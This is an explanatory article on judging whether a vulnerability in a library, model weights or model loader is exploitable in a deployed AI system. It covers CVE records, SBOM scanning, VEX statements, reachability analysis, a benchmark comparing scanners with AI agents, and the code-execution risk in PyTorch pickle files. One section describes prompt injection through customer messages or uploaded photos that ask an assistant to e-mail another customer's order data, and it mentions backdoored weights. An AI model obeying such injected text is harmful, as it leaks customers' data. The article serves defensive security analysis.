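# When a vulnerability in a model, library or tool is exploitable in an AI system built on it

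## What it means for a component to be affected and a system to be exploitable

Most AI systems in commercial use are built largely from components made by others. A company that puts a chatbot on its website usually takes a pretrained model from one supplier and a library for loading it from another, then connects both to its own data with software that others maintain. Any of these components can have a security flaw. When one is found, somebody usually publishes an advisory that names the component, the affected versions and the fix. The company then has to work out whether the flaw matters to its own system.

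A flaw in a component often doesn't make the system built on it exploitable. *Vulnerability-Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2021), a one-page note from the NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, gives the usual reasons: the flawed code is not included in the finished product, or a protection elsewhere in the software blocks the attack. Whether a component is affected and whether a system is exploitable are therefore separate questions. A component is affected if its version, file or weights fall within what an advisory or study describes as flawed. A system is exploitable if an attacker with some stated access can trigger the flaw in that deployment and cause harm. A deployment is one running system with its configuration, network exposure, data, tools and permissions.

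### The parts of an AI system and how each can fail

A hypothetical furniture retailer runs a customer-service assistant on its website. Customers describe a problem and upload photos of damaged goods. The assistant then looks up the order, proposes a refund or replacement, and emails a confirmation.

The system is built around a pretrained model, which the retailer downloaded as a file of weights, the numbers that training produced. A loading library turns that file into a working model in memory. An inference server accepts requests over the network and runs the model on them. An orchestration framework assembles each prompt, keeps track of the conversation and passes the model's output to tools, including the e-mail sender. The system also contains a lot of ordinary software, such as the image library that decodes customers' photographs.

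Flaws take different forms in different components. Some file formats for weights can carry executable code, so a library that loads a malicious file runs the attacker's program. A malformed request may crash an inference server or do worse. An orchestration framework that handles sessions carelessly can show one customer another customer's conversation. A tool may be vulnerable through the text that goes into a prompt. The GCVE vulnerability database (2026) lists such a flaw in Amazon's strands-agents-tools, a package of tools for AI agents, in every version before 0.8.5. A flaw in a model's weights is a behaviour, not a mistake in a line of code. The published record mixes all of these, so Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had to build a classifier to sort the disclosures of 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, AI supply-chain flaws and adversarial attacks on models.

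Suppose an advisory appears for the retailer's image library. Every version before 4.3 mishandles memory when it decodes one old image format, and a crafted file can make the library run an attacker's code. The retailer has version 4.1.

### How the alert arrives

The advisory will carry a CVE identifier, a public label for one disclosed vulnerability. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, often the makers of the products concerned, assign these labels and publish a record for each. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and products that share the same flawed code share one identifier. The retailer is unlikely to get a separate CVE for its assistant, because the image library's record serves for every system that contains the library.

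Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 CVE records for 2025 and quotes a forecast of about 70,000 for 2026. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether a given organisation should deal with it first.

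To find out which vulnerability records apply to its system, the retailer needs a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product with their names, versions and suppliers. A scanner compares the list with databases of known vulnerabilities and raises an alert when a component's version falls within a published range of affected versions. Here the SBOM lists image library 4.1 and the vulnerability record covers versions before 4.3, so the scanner reports a match.

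The method can both raise false alarms and miss real vulnerabilities. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, checked scanner alerts by hand in a case study and judged 92.0% of them false, mostly because the application never ran the flawed code. Analysing which functions call which others removed 61.9% of the false alarms. At those rates, the analysis would reduce 100 alerts to about 43, of which eight would be real, assuming it removed no real ones.

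Misses are harder to count. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues, 2026) describes code that a product depends on but its SBOM doesn't list, and copied variants of components that scanners identify inconsistently. Python is the main language of AI software, and its standard installer, pip, keeps no lock file recording the exact versions used in a build. Zhou and colleagues trace much of the inaccuracy in SBOMs to tools that have to work without a lock file. An image library installed as a dependency of a dependency is the kind of component that gets left out of an SBOM.

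Scanners also disagree widely. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven tools on the same 48 software containers and got totals ranging from 191 to 18,680 vulnerabilities. The two tools that agreed most shared 69% of their combined findings. A tool's choice of databases explained more of the difference than any other factor the study tested. An alert, or the lack of one, is therefore little more than a reason to investigate.

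### Five conditions

Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *SCARVA*, reduce the question to two requirements: a path that an attacker controls must lead from the application's exposed surface to the flawed code, and the program must be able to get into the state that triggers the flaw. Taking these apart a little further, and adding defences, gives five conditions:

1. Presence: the deployment contains the flawed code.
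2. Reach: execution can get from some point where the system accepts input to that code.
3. Control: an attacker can shape the data that arrives there.
4. Configuration: the settings, platform and running state that the flaw needs are in place.
5. No block: no defence stops the effect.

The system is exploitable only if all five conditions are true, so a single false one is enough to make it not exploitable. In practice, it is harder to be sure that a system is not exploitable than that it is. A working attack proves exploitability, while somebody who claims the opposite has to trust that they overlooked no path. Barsch and colleagues call proof of non-exploitability an unsolvable problem and settle for evidence that a human analyst can check.

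The retailer first checks whether the flawed decoder is present. The version number suggests it is, but whoever built the library may have left it out. The retailer inspects the installed package and finds the decoder.

Reachability analysis checks whether an application can run the vulnerable code, often using a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. The assistant's upload code calls the library's general "open" function, which picks a decoder based on the file's contents, so there is a path to every decoder, including the old one. Other applications may use a vulnerable library without ever running the flawed code. For example, applications that used the encryption library OpenSSL only to generate random numbers never ran the code that contained Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw.

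The control condition is clearly met here because any customer can upload a file. If only the retailer's staff could add images, it would fail unless somebody stole a staff password. That exception matters because most exploitability judgements cover one vulnerability at a time. At the July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys warned that individual weaknesses can become more serious in combination.

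The retailer's configuration allows only two common image formats, so the library never selects the old decoder. The condition is false and the assistant is not exploitable, although it contains a flawed library and takes files from strangers. Barsch and colleagues describe a real case with the same structure. The database MongoDB 8.2.6 includes an outdated version of the compression library Brotli with a known flaw, but does not use Brotli for network messages by default. They contrast it with the web server nginx 1.4.7, which used a version of OpenSSL that contained Heartbleed. An attacker could trigger that flaw by connecting to an ordinary HTTPS page.

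(The line between reach and configuration is blurry. Barsch and colleagues describe the Brotli code as reachable, in the sense that it is linked into the program, and still conclude that no attacker-controlled path leads to it. The verdict comes out the same wherever one files the reason.)

If a system is safe only because of a setting, changing that setting can make it exploitable. Six months later, customers complain that their scanned receipts won't upload, and a developer switches on all image formats. The assistant is now exploitable, although the library version, the CVE record and the scanner's output haven't changed. No new advisory will flag the change, because the CVE Program's rules discourage treating a documented, non-default change by an authorised user as a vulnerability in its own right. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial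 scheme for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software, now recommends that records state the relevant configurations, authentication requirements and assumptions about exposure. Such a record would warn a developer who read it before changing the setting.

The last factor is the system's defences. Suppose the retailer decodes uploads in a sandbox, a restricted process with no network access and no passwords. An attacker's code can run there but can't reach customer records or the e-mail tool. The attacker can still crash the decoder repeatedly, so that nobody else can send a photograph. Loss of availability counts as harm under the CVE definition, so the sandbox makes the flaw much less dangerous but doesn't block it.

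Engineering teams can spend more time deciding whether a vulnerability is exploitable than they would need to fix it, as Chris Nims of Capital One said at the forum. He is surely right about a single library with a clean update, and the retailer should install 4.3. The analysis is worth the time when a team has hundreds of alerts, when the update breaks something else, or when there is no update to install.

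### How VEX states the result

Suppliers who have done the analysis can publish the result as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a machine-readable statement of a product's status with respect to one vulnerability. The US cybersecurity agency CISA coordinated work on the format, and its *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) allows four statuses. "Not affected" means that the product needs no remediation. "Affected" means that the statement's author recommends action, which the statement must describe. "Fixed" means that the listed versions contain a fix, and "under investigation" means that nobody has reached a final answer yet. There is no default status, so readers can't infer a product's status from the absence of a statement.

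An author who chooses "not affected" must give a reason, either in free text or as one of five standard justifications. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) illustrates each justification, and the five match the conditions above fairly well.

| VEX justification | Condition that fails | Example from CISA | In the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component_not_present | Presence | A product without any Java code cannot have the Log4j flaw | The assistant takes no photographs and includes no image library |
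| Vulnerable_code_not_present | Presence | The compiler stripped out the flawed function | The build leaves out the old decoder |
| Vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path | Reach | An application uses OpenSSL only for random numbers | The library is installed, but nothing calls it |
| Vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary | Control | Only a hardware malfunction calls the flawed logging code | Only the retailer's own catalogue images get to the library |
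| Inline_mitigations_already_exist | No block | A built-in firewall that users cannot change closes off the port | A fixed gateway rejects old-format files before they get to the library |

The table has no separate row for configuration, and CISA's examples place it under other rows. Code that runs only on a hardware module nobody installed goes under the execution path, and closed network ports go under attacker control. CISA accepts built-in mitigations only if they completely prevent exploitation by known routes, attackers cannot subvert them, and users cannot configure or disable them. The retailer's sandbox would fail the first condition. If the retailer sold its assistant to other shops, each with its own administrator, the format setting would fail the last.

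Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)*, which documents the statements for the company's hardened container images, uses "not affected" to mean only that a vulnerability is not exploitable in the image as shipped. Anyone who later changes the image has to reassess whether the vulnerability is exploitable.

None of this makes a VEX statement true. CISA describes the justifications as assertions that a reader may accept or reject, and also puts chained attacks involving future or unknown risks out of scope. Zhou and colleagues stress that VEX is a format for communicating a result and does no analysis. A model record in CycloneDX's *Vulnerability Exploitability*, the documentation of a widely used SBOM standard, shows how much can hang on the author's word. It marks a billing application with the critical Log4j flaw as "not affected" because the application validates its input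 extensively, and encourages customers to upgrade all the same. The advice is sensible. Input validation protects the application only if it covers every route to the flawed code, and the record contains no evidence on that point. (CycloneDX also has its own names for the justifications; this one is "protected_by_mitigating_control".)

The word "affected" causes confusion because its meaning depends on where it appears. In a CVE record, it describes the product named there, which in the example is the image library. In a scanner's report, it generally means that a version matched. In VEX, it describes the whole product and implies that somebody should act. CISA notes that VEX is commonly used to state that a subcomponent is affected but the product containing it is not, which is the retailer's position as long as the old format stays off. The tools that Churakova and colleagues tested produce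 VEX reports by looking up dependencies in vulnerability databases, so a VEX file can list a product as affected without anyone having judged whether it is exploitable.

### The same questions about the weights

Now suppose that the problem is in the model. A published study finds that the retailer's pretrained model is unusually vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in the model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's words as one stream of text, and a customer's message, or writing visible in an uploaded photograph, can contain a request to e-mail somebody else's order details. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has had an entry for this weakness since 2024, according to the history that CIRCL (2024) reproduces. If the study is right, the component is affected, but that doesn't settle whether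 the assistant is exploitable.

The retailer can establish that the model is present by comparing its file with the one in the study. But no function contains the weakness and no compiler can remove it, so the phrase "vulnerable code not present" has no clear meaning here. If the retailer has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on its own conversations), the files no longer match, but the mismatch is not evidence that the weakness is gone. A backdoor (a behaviour that somebody planted to appear only on a chosen trigger) fits the older vocabulary better, because it belongs to particular weights that users can identify and replace.

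Reachability means almost nothing for a vulnerability in the model, because every customer message reaches the model and so the test rules nothing out. The retailer wants to know whether any input that its deployment accepts will produce the bad behaviour, and a call graph cannot show that.

The requirement that an attacker control some input still applies in full, and more kinds of input meet it. The attacker needs a way to get text to the model, and the chat window, the photographs and any order notes that customers can write all provide one.

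Configuration still matters, but only in part. The image library's format setting determined whether the flaw could be exploited at all, while the wording of the retailer's instructions and the choice of connected tools only change how often an injection works. A low success rate protects the system less than it might seem, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.99^{100}$).

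A filter that looks for hostile text will miss some of it, so it cannot meet CISA's standard of complete prevention. The CVE Program's rules generally do not treat a way around an inherently imperfect detector as a vulnerability. According to a post by the security vendor Zafran, *no cve no problem the dangerous blind spot in ai security*, the program's AI working group has made a similar distinction for prompt injection: a bypass of detection usually gets no CVE, while an injection that exposes personal data can. By contrast, if the e-mail tool can send only a fixed confirmation, and only to the address on the customer's own order, then it doesn't matter what the model writes, and the retailer can again answer with a plain "no" for that particular harm.

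NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model that obeys a hostile prompt is performing inference as designed, much as a database works as designed when an application carelessly passes it an attacker's query. The flaw, it argues, belongs to the application that failed to control access. The only exception it allows is deliberately poisoned weights. NVIDIA sells software that loads and serves models, and also releases models, so it is not a neutral party, but the argument works for the retailer's e-mail tool.

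Under the CVE Program's rules, if there is a secure way to use an upstream product's functionality, each downstream product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE. If there is no secure way, a single CVE covers them all. NVIDIA's position assumes that a secure way exists, so it applies only where that is true. The assumption is plausible for an assistant that can send only one kind of e-mail to one address, but someone would have to show that it holds for an assistant that reads strangers' mail and can reply without restriction.

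## Seventy-five dependency alerts judged by experts, scanners and AI agents

In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and programs built on them. They identified the libraries each application requires, directly or through other libraries, and looked up the versions in vulnerability databases. They found that 49% of the applications depended on at least one library with a known vulnerability. Pillow, which Python programs use to open images, had the most critical vulnerabilities of any library in the collection.

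*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code repositories of 52 open-source language models. Only 33 had a file listing their dependencies, and 25 of those 33 (75.8%) allowed at least one vulnerable version of a dependency.

Both studies only compare version numbers, so they test just one of the five conditions, presence, and neither figure is a count of exploitable systems. Liu and colleagues don't fully test even presence, because they count a requirement such as "version 2 or later" as vulnerable if any version in the range has a flaw, although somebody who installs the software today will usually get the newest one. Many of the programs that Ma and colleagues collected are probably demonstrations with little to steal, since nearly two thirds had no more than 50 likes.

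Figures on how far a flaw spreads need the same caution. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) maps the dependencies among 13,486 packages for language-model software. More than 1,300 of them depend directly or indirectly on transformers, a library for loading and running models. A flaw in transformers could set off an alert for all of these packages, but an attacker could exploit it only through those that run the flawed code on data the attacker can influence.

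### Finding a path to the flawed code

To trace a path to the flawed code, an analyst must know which function contains the flaw, but advisories rarely name it. The CVE Program added a field for function names to its record format in 2024. Patel, Snit and Polychronakis report in *Supply Chain Reaction* that only 105 of 65,000 records from 2022 to 2024 use it. Their tool works out the names from the code that the published fix changed.

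dep-scan's *The reachability model*, part of the documentation of an open-source scanner, describes a way round the gap. The scanner works out which packages lie on some path through the application before it consults any advisory, so it doesn't need function names. The price is precision. An application that calls one harmless function in a package counts as reaching the whole package.

Once the function is identified, the tool builds a call graph. An example in the documentation of the programming language Go has a vulnerable function, V, and a small program with three entry points, A, B and C. A calls D, D calls a function named Foo, and Foo calls V. B reaches V through E, which calls D. C also calls a function named Foo, but that one belongs to a different type of object and calls nothing.

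The last step is to search the graph for a path from an entry point to the flawed function. In the example, the search finds paths to V from A and B but none from C, so an application that used only C could not trigger the flaw. One entry point may have many paths to the flawed function, and Go's tool gives priority to short ones, which are easier for a programmer to check.

Call graphs contain errors because a tool that reads the source code often can't tell which function a call will run. D also accepts an object of any type from its caller and calls Foo on it, so the tool may not know which of the two Foo functions will run. A maintainer of govulncheck, Go's vulnerability scanner, describes the general problem as undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it for every case. The scanner therefore over-approximates by including calls that might happen, so some of the paths it reports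 can never occur.

Conditions in the code also produce false paths, because a call graph includes a call without the condition that controls it. For example, a program may call a flawed function only if it is running on an old operating system, or only if a constant that the developers set to "off" is on.

Missed paths are the more dangerous error because they make a real flaw look harmless. They arise when a program decides at run time what to call. Suppose the retailer's image library keeps each decoder in a separate module and imports the module by name when it opens a file in that decoder's format. No line of source code calls the old decoder directly, so a call graph may show it as unreachable. But once the retailer has switched on all image formats, any customer can make the old decoder run.

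Reflection, a language feature that lets a program look up a function by name at run time, has the same effect. So do plugins, which an administrator may install long after the analysis. Go (2022) warns in its govulncheck documentation that the tool does not report vulnerable code that a program reaches only through reflection. Govulncheck also analyses one build configuration at a time, and another configuration may have different known vulnerabilities.

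AI software is hard to analyze this way. Much of it is written in Python, which resolves most calls at run time, and many Python packages contain compiled code that a Python call graph leaves out. In an agent, part of the call path can run through the model, which selects the next tool to call.

Estimates of the benefit of call analysis vary. It removed more than half of the false alarms in Zhou and colleagues' case study. Patel and colleagues applied their tool to about 24,000 compiled programs and libraries from Debian Linux and 510 CVEs, and it reduced the number of files flagged for a given CVE by 28% on average. They treat the removed alerts as false positives and regard 28% as a lower bound because their call graphs tend to include too many paths. An expert has to judge case by case whether a removed alert was really false.

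### What the experts decided

In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) had experts do this for 75 alerts. The researchers searched the 100 most popular GitHub repositories with permissive licences for code changes proposed since 2021 that mentioned a CVE and altered the project's list of dependencies. The final set covers 67 CVEs and 35 projects, with 30 cases in Go, 25 in Java and 20 in Python. The median project has about 273,000 lines of code.

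Five annotators with experience in software engineering and security spent roughly half an hour on each case, with access to the full source code. They first labelled the same 15 cases independently and disagreed on some of them, reaching a Fleiss' kappa of 0.667 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After discussing their differences, they divided up the remaining cases, and at least one colleague reviewed each label. The reviewers confirmed 88.3% of the labels without changes.

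The annotators judged 22 of the 75 projects (29.3%) affected in the VEX sense. In 38 cases (50.7%), the flawed code was among the dependencies but the project had no path to it. In the other 15, the flawed code was absent, needed a setting that was off by default, or needed an environment that the project doesn't provide.

The 29.3% share of real flaws is much higher than the 8% that Zhou and colleagues found in their case study. One likely reason is that every VEX-Bench case began with a developer who thought the CVE was worth a code change. The 29.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many alerts in an ordinary scanner report are real.

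The labels could be wrong in either direction. Annotators were supposed to label a project affected only if they could point to a path, so they may have missed paths that run through reflection or a plugin, as tools do. Nobody attacked the 22 projects labeled affected to see whether the flaws worked.

One of the configuration cases concerns Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, and CVE-2023-47248, a flaw in the Python data library PyArrow. Pitrou's advisory, *CVE-2023-47248* (2023), states that PyArrow versions 0.14.0 to 14.0.0 allow an attacker to run code if an application reads certain data files from untrusted sources. OSV's *CVE-2023-47248* (2023) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. Airflow contained PyArrow and had a path to the vulnerable behaviour, but the annotators labelled it not affected because the configuration switch that controls this path is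 off by default.

As with the retailer's image formats, the verdict changes if a company has turned the switch on, and the company then has to find out who can supply the data files. Shi and colleagues don't name the switch, so an administrator who wants to rely on their label has to identify it first. The advisory also offers a separate package, pyarrow-hotfix, that disables the vulnerability in older versions of PyArrow. A company that installed it would be safe from the flaw, but a scanner that checks only PyArrow's version number would keep raising the alert.

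### What the scanners found

Shi and colleagues ran two widely used scanners, OSV-Scanner and Trivy, on all 75 cases. On the 30 Go cases they also tested OSV-Scanner's reachability mode and govulncheck. They left Java and Python out of the reachability test because reliable records of which functions are vulnerable exist only for Go. They report percentages, which can be converted back into numbers of cases because the totals are small. The agents' figures in the table are averages over three runs.

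| Tool | Cases | Alerts | Real flaws found | Real flaws missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner | 75 | 62 | 17 | 5 | 45 |
| Trivy | 75 | 50 | 13 | 9 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (agent) | 75 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 2.7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 (agent) | 75 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| OSV-Scanner, plain mode | 30 (Go) | 29 | 7 | 0 | 22 |
| OSV-Scanner, reachability mode | 30 (Go) | 21 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| govulncheck | 30 (Go) | 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

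About three in four alerts from the ordinary scanners are wrong, and the absence of an alert is no more informative. Trivy raised no alert in 25 cases, and nine of those (36%) contained a real flaw, a higher proportion than in the benchmark as a whole.

Reachability analysis helps only modestly. On the Go cases, OSV-Scanner raises 29 alerts in plain mode, of which seven are real, and 21 in reachability mode, of which six are real. The total falls by 28%, the same as in the Debian study, but the alerts removed include one real flaw along with seven false alerts.

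In 70% of the remaining false alerts, the tool reported a path to code that the experts had judged unreachable.

Govulncheck must build a project before it can analyse it, and only 19 of the 30 projects built successfully. The published accuracy figure can be reproduced only by counting the 11 failed builds as wrong answers. On that reading, four of the five flaws it missed were in projects it never analysed, and the fifth was in a project it analysed without finding a path to the flaw.

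The failures probably also explain why OSV-Scanner's reachability mode did better. OSV-Scanner's *Source Scanning* states that this mode uses the govulncheck library for Go, so one would expect the two to agree. If OSV-Scanner keeps its version-based alert whenever a project won't build, it would raise up to 20 alerts, six of them real, which is within one alert of the actual result. If it does this, much of the difference between finding two real flaws and finding six comes from what each tool does when its analysis fails.

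### What the agents found

Shi and colleagues tested nine language models as agents, which could read files, run commands and search the web. They gave each agent only a project's source code and a CVE identifier. The agent had ten minutes to find out what the vulnerability was, decide whether it affected the project and, if it didn't, choose a reason.

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the yes-or-no question, 89.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 88.4%. All the accuracy scores look better than they are, because a program that always answered "not affected" would score 70.7% and find none of the real flaws. The weakest model, MiniMax-M2.7, scored only slightly higher, at 71.1%.

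Recall, the share of real flaws that an agent finds, is a better guide for security work. A false alarm wastes perhaps half an hour of an analyst's time, while a missed flaw stays in the product, marked as harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 87.9% and GPT-5.5 had 72.7%. Per run, Claude missed an average of 2.7 of the 22 real flaws and raised six false alarms, while GPT-5.5 missed six and raised two. Claude is the better choice if a missed flaw does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a false alarm, and for most companies it surely does far more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at under three cents a case, found nine of the 22 flaws.

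GPT-5.5, the most accurate agent, raised two false alerts, while OSV-Scanner, which only compares versions, raised 45. That makes the agent far more useful to someone with a long list of alerts to review, but it found one fewer of the real flaws in this set than the scanner did.

These differences are based on 22 flaws and three runs. On identical source code, recall varied between runs with a standard deviation of about one and a half cases for Claude and two for GPT-5.5. A second run might therefore catch a flaw the first missed, though Shi and colleagues don't test whether combining runs improves the result.

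The agents were worse at giving the right reason. GPT-5.5 chose the correct label in 78.2% of cases and Claude in 76.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 73.5% on macro-F1, which weights every category equally regardless of size, and no other model exceeded 65%. The reason matters because someone has to recheck the alert after a new feature is added if the code was unreachable, or after the settings change if the configuration protected the product.

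Some of the errors are debatable. GPT-5.5 often answered that an attack required a configuration change where the experts said the code was unreachable. Shi and colleagues reviewed five such cases and found both explanations valid in four, because the default settings left no active path to the vulnerable code but different settings would have created one. The benchmark accepts only one answer per case and gives unreachability precedence. Claude's typical mistake was to call unreachable code exploitable. This wastes time but is safer than dismissing a vulnerability that is exploitable.

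The instructions to the agents may also have encouraged a shallow search. They include a sample answer about Pillow in which the analyst searches the project's own source code for the name of the vulnerable module, finds no mention of it and concludes that the vulnerable code is unreachable. This is reasonable evidence about direct calls, but it would miss an application that calls the vulnerable function through another library.

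It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI systems. VEX-Bench draws on popular software in general, and the agents did worst on Python, the language that matters most for AI. Four representative agents averaged 71.3% on Python for status F1, a score that combines precision and recall, against 81.3% on Go. The agents also saw only a snapshot of each project's source code. They could not know which settings a particular company had changed or who could send data to its servers, so their verdicts apply to default conditions. The newest of the nine models came out in April 2026. Later models may well do better on the code, but they would still need information about the deployment that the source code doesn't contain.

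### When a tool writes the VEX statement

Some tools turn the result of a reachability analysis directly into a VEX statement. Govulncheck does this without requiring a person to approve the statement. According to its source code (Go, 2024), it writes "affected" if it finds a call to the vulnerable function. If the program imports the vulnerable package but the tool finds no call, it writes "not affected" and gives the reason that the code is not in the execution path. If the program doesn't import the package, it also writes "not affected", with the reason that the code is not present.

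In a discussion of the feature on the issue page for Go's *x/vuln*, the project that contains govulncheck, a security maintainer for the server software Kubernetes described regularly receiving reports from users whose commercial scanners had flagged harmless Go dependencies. A machine-readable answer would save both sides a lot of correspondence.

Finding no path doesn't prove that no path exists, which is what the VEX justification asserts. VEX-Bench gives a rough idea of the error rate. Among the 19 Go projects that govulncheck managed to build, it raised no alert in ten cases, and one of the ten was a real flaw. If it had issued a "not affected" statement for each of the ten, one in ten would have been false. With so few cases, the true rate could be much lower or much higher. By the same calculation, about one in 20 of Claude's "not affected" verdicts was wrong, and about one in ten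 of GPT-5.5's.

A false statement can also do more damage than a missed alert, because other software acts on it. DefectDojo, a platform for managing security findings, records an imported "not in execute path" statement as a false positive. Suppose the supplier of the retailer's assistant issued such a statement because its tool missed the dynamically imported decoder. The retailer's own scanner might have caught the old version of the library, but the supplier's statement would give the retailer a reason to disregard that finding.

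dep-scan applies a more careful rule to missing data. If it has no reachability information about a package, it writes "under investigation". A package that is present but that no path reaches still becomes "not affected", and a package on any path from an entry point becomes "affected". The second rule would mark the retailer's assistant as affected while the old image format was still off. That would be a nuisance, but it would at least make somebody look.

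DevGuard's *Prove a Finding Is Not Exploitable*, a guide for people who write these statements, treats "not in execute path" as a claim about the shipped program that needs evidence, and recommends checking the compiled packages for the vulnerable function. *CGA-p3x5-7whx-gcv4*, an entry by the software supplier Chainguard, gives an example for a package that seems to exist for testing scanners. It lists the package as "not affected" because the vulnerable code is not present, and notes that govulncheck found no affected symbols (function names) in the compiled program. This claim is narrower than one about every possible execution path, and anyone with a copy of the program can repeat the check.

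## PyTorch and model files that can run code when loaded

Reachability analysis can show that a vulnerability is not exploitable in an application that never calls the flawed function. It is much less useful when the flaw is in the code that loads the model, because the application has to run that code. PyTorch, the main library for building and running models, is the standard example. Its torch.load function reads a saved model from a file, which can contain instructions as well as numbers.

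### Why loading can run code

A model in memory is a collection of linked Python objects, such as layers, settings and arrays of weights. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that the library saves these objects by default with pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and a small interpreter inside Python runs those instructions when a program loads the file.

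Most of the instructions do harmless things like create a number or add an item to a list. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Legitimate files need these, for example to call the PyTorch function that rebuilds an array. But pickle doesn't limit which function a file can name, so a malicious file can name one that runs operating-system commands. The commands run during loading, before anyone sends the model a prompt, and with all the permissions of the program that loads the file.

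PyTorch stores a model's weights and the instructions in separate parts of the file. An attacker can therefore add instructions to a good model without changing its weights, and the model will work as well as before.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have publicised the danger of pickle files since 2011. PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that models are programs, that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code, and that the project does not regard this as a vulnerability in PyTorch. An application that loads strangers' pickle files without restriction therefore lets those strangers run code in it, and its owner will not learn of this from a CVE against PyTorch.

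### The restricted mode and CVE-2025-32434

PyTorch 1.13 introduced a restricted mode for torch.load, turned on with weights_only=True. In this mode, torch.load accepts only the functions and classes needed to rebuild plain arrays of weights and a few basic types, and rejects a file that refers to anything else. This mode has been the default since version 2.6.

In April 2025, PyTorch published an advisory for CVE-2025-32434, a flaw found by Ji'an Zhou that let a malicious file run code even when loaded in this restricted mode. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), a copy of the advisory, rates the flaw critical and lists every version before 2.6.0 as affected and 2.6.0 as fixed. *CVE-2025-32434 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, also lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. The flaw most affected careful users who had turned on the restricted mode because PyTorch's documentation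 called it safe.

A scanner will raise this alert for any application with PyTorch 2.5.1, including one that loads its files with the restriction off. That application never runs the flawed code, so its supplier could truthfully publish a VEX statement with the reason "vulnerable code not in execute path". But any malicious pickle file it loads can take over the application without exploiting a flaw. If the supplier upgrades to 2.6.0 but leaves the restriction explicitly off, the alert disappears, but the application is as exposed as before.

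This case is realistic because the restricted mode blocks many legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a function that the restricted mode does not allow. Those 219 repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries therefore turn the restricted mode off themselves. The language-processing library flair does this in its loading function, so a developer who calls that function may never see the setting. An administrator can set an environment variable that forces the restricted mode on for every call, but models that need disallowed functions will then fail to load.

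The restricted mode still had a flaw after the fix in 2.6.0. In January 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026) described how a malicious file can corrupt memory and potentially run code in versions before 2.10.0, even in this mode. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in its "trixie" release as vulnerable. The security policy that came with 2.6.0 had called the restricted mode secure only "to our knowledge".

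(Even the version match can go wrong here. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) files the flaw under the package name "pytorch", but the package that Python users install is called "torch". A separate entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), covers that name. A scanner that had only the "pytorch" entry would stay silent about nearly every real installation.)

### Three deployments of the same version

Suppose three companies run PyTorch 2.5.1 with the restricted mode on and load their models from pickle files. A scanner raises the same alert for each, and a call graph shows the same path to torch.load. In all three, the flawed code is present and reachable, and the settings it needs are in place. The companies differ only in who can choose or alter the model file.

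The furniture retailer trained its own model and keeps the file in internal storage. It has recorded the file's hash, a short value computed from the contents that changes if anything in the file does. Each time the assistant starts, it recomputes the hash and loads the file only if it matches the recorded one. Website customers cannot influence this file. An attacker would have to change both the file and the recorded hash, and somebody with that much access could probably change the application itself. The retailer can reasonably conclude that an outside attacker cannot exploit CVE-2025-32434. The matching VEX reason is that an adversary cannot control the vulnerable code.

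A rival shop uses a public model and downloads the latest version from Hugging Face whenever its server restarts. Its customers can't influence the file either, but the model's publisher can, and so can anyone who steals the publisher's password. An attacker with that access can exploit the deployment even if nobody at the shop makes a mistake that day, because the next restart loads whatever file is there. The shop can't know how well the publisher protects the account. Kellas and colleagues cite several discoveries of malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, including some that steal passwords and others that give the attacker remote control of the machine.

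The third company runs models that its customers upload, so anyone with an account could be an attacker. The restricted mode was the main protection against an uploaded file running code on the company's server. CVE-2025-32434 lets a file bypass that protection, so the deployment is exploitable unless something else limits what the code can do. Upgrading to 2.6.0 fixes this flaw but leaves the company open to CVE-2026-24747. Version 2.10.0 fixes both, but PyTorch warns that the restricted mode doesn't guard against denial of service, so a customer may still be able to crash the loader.

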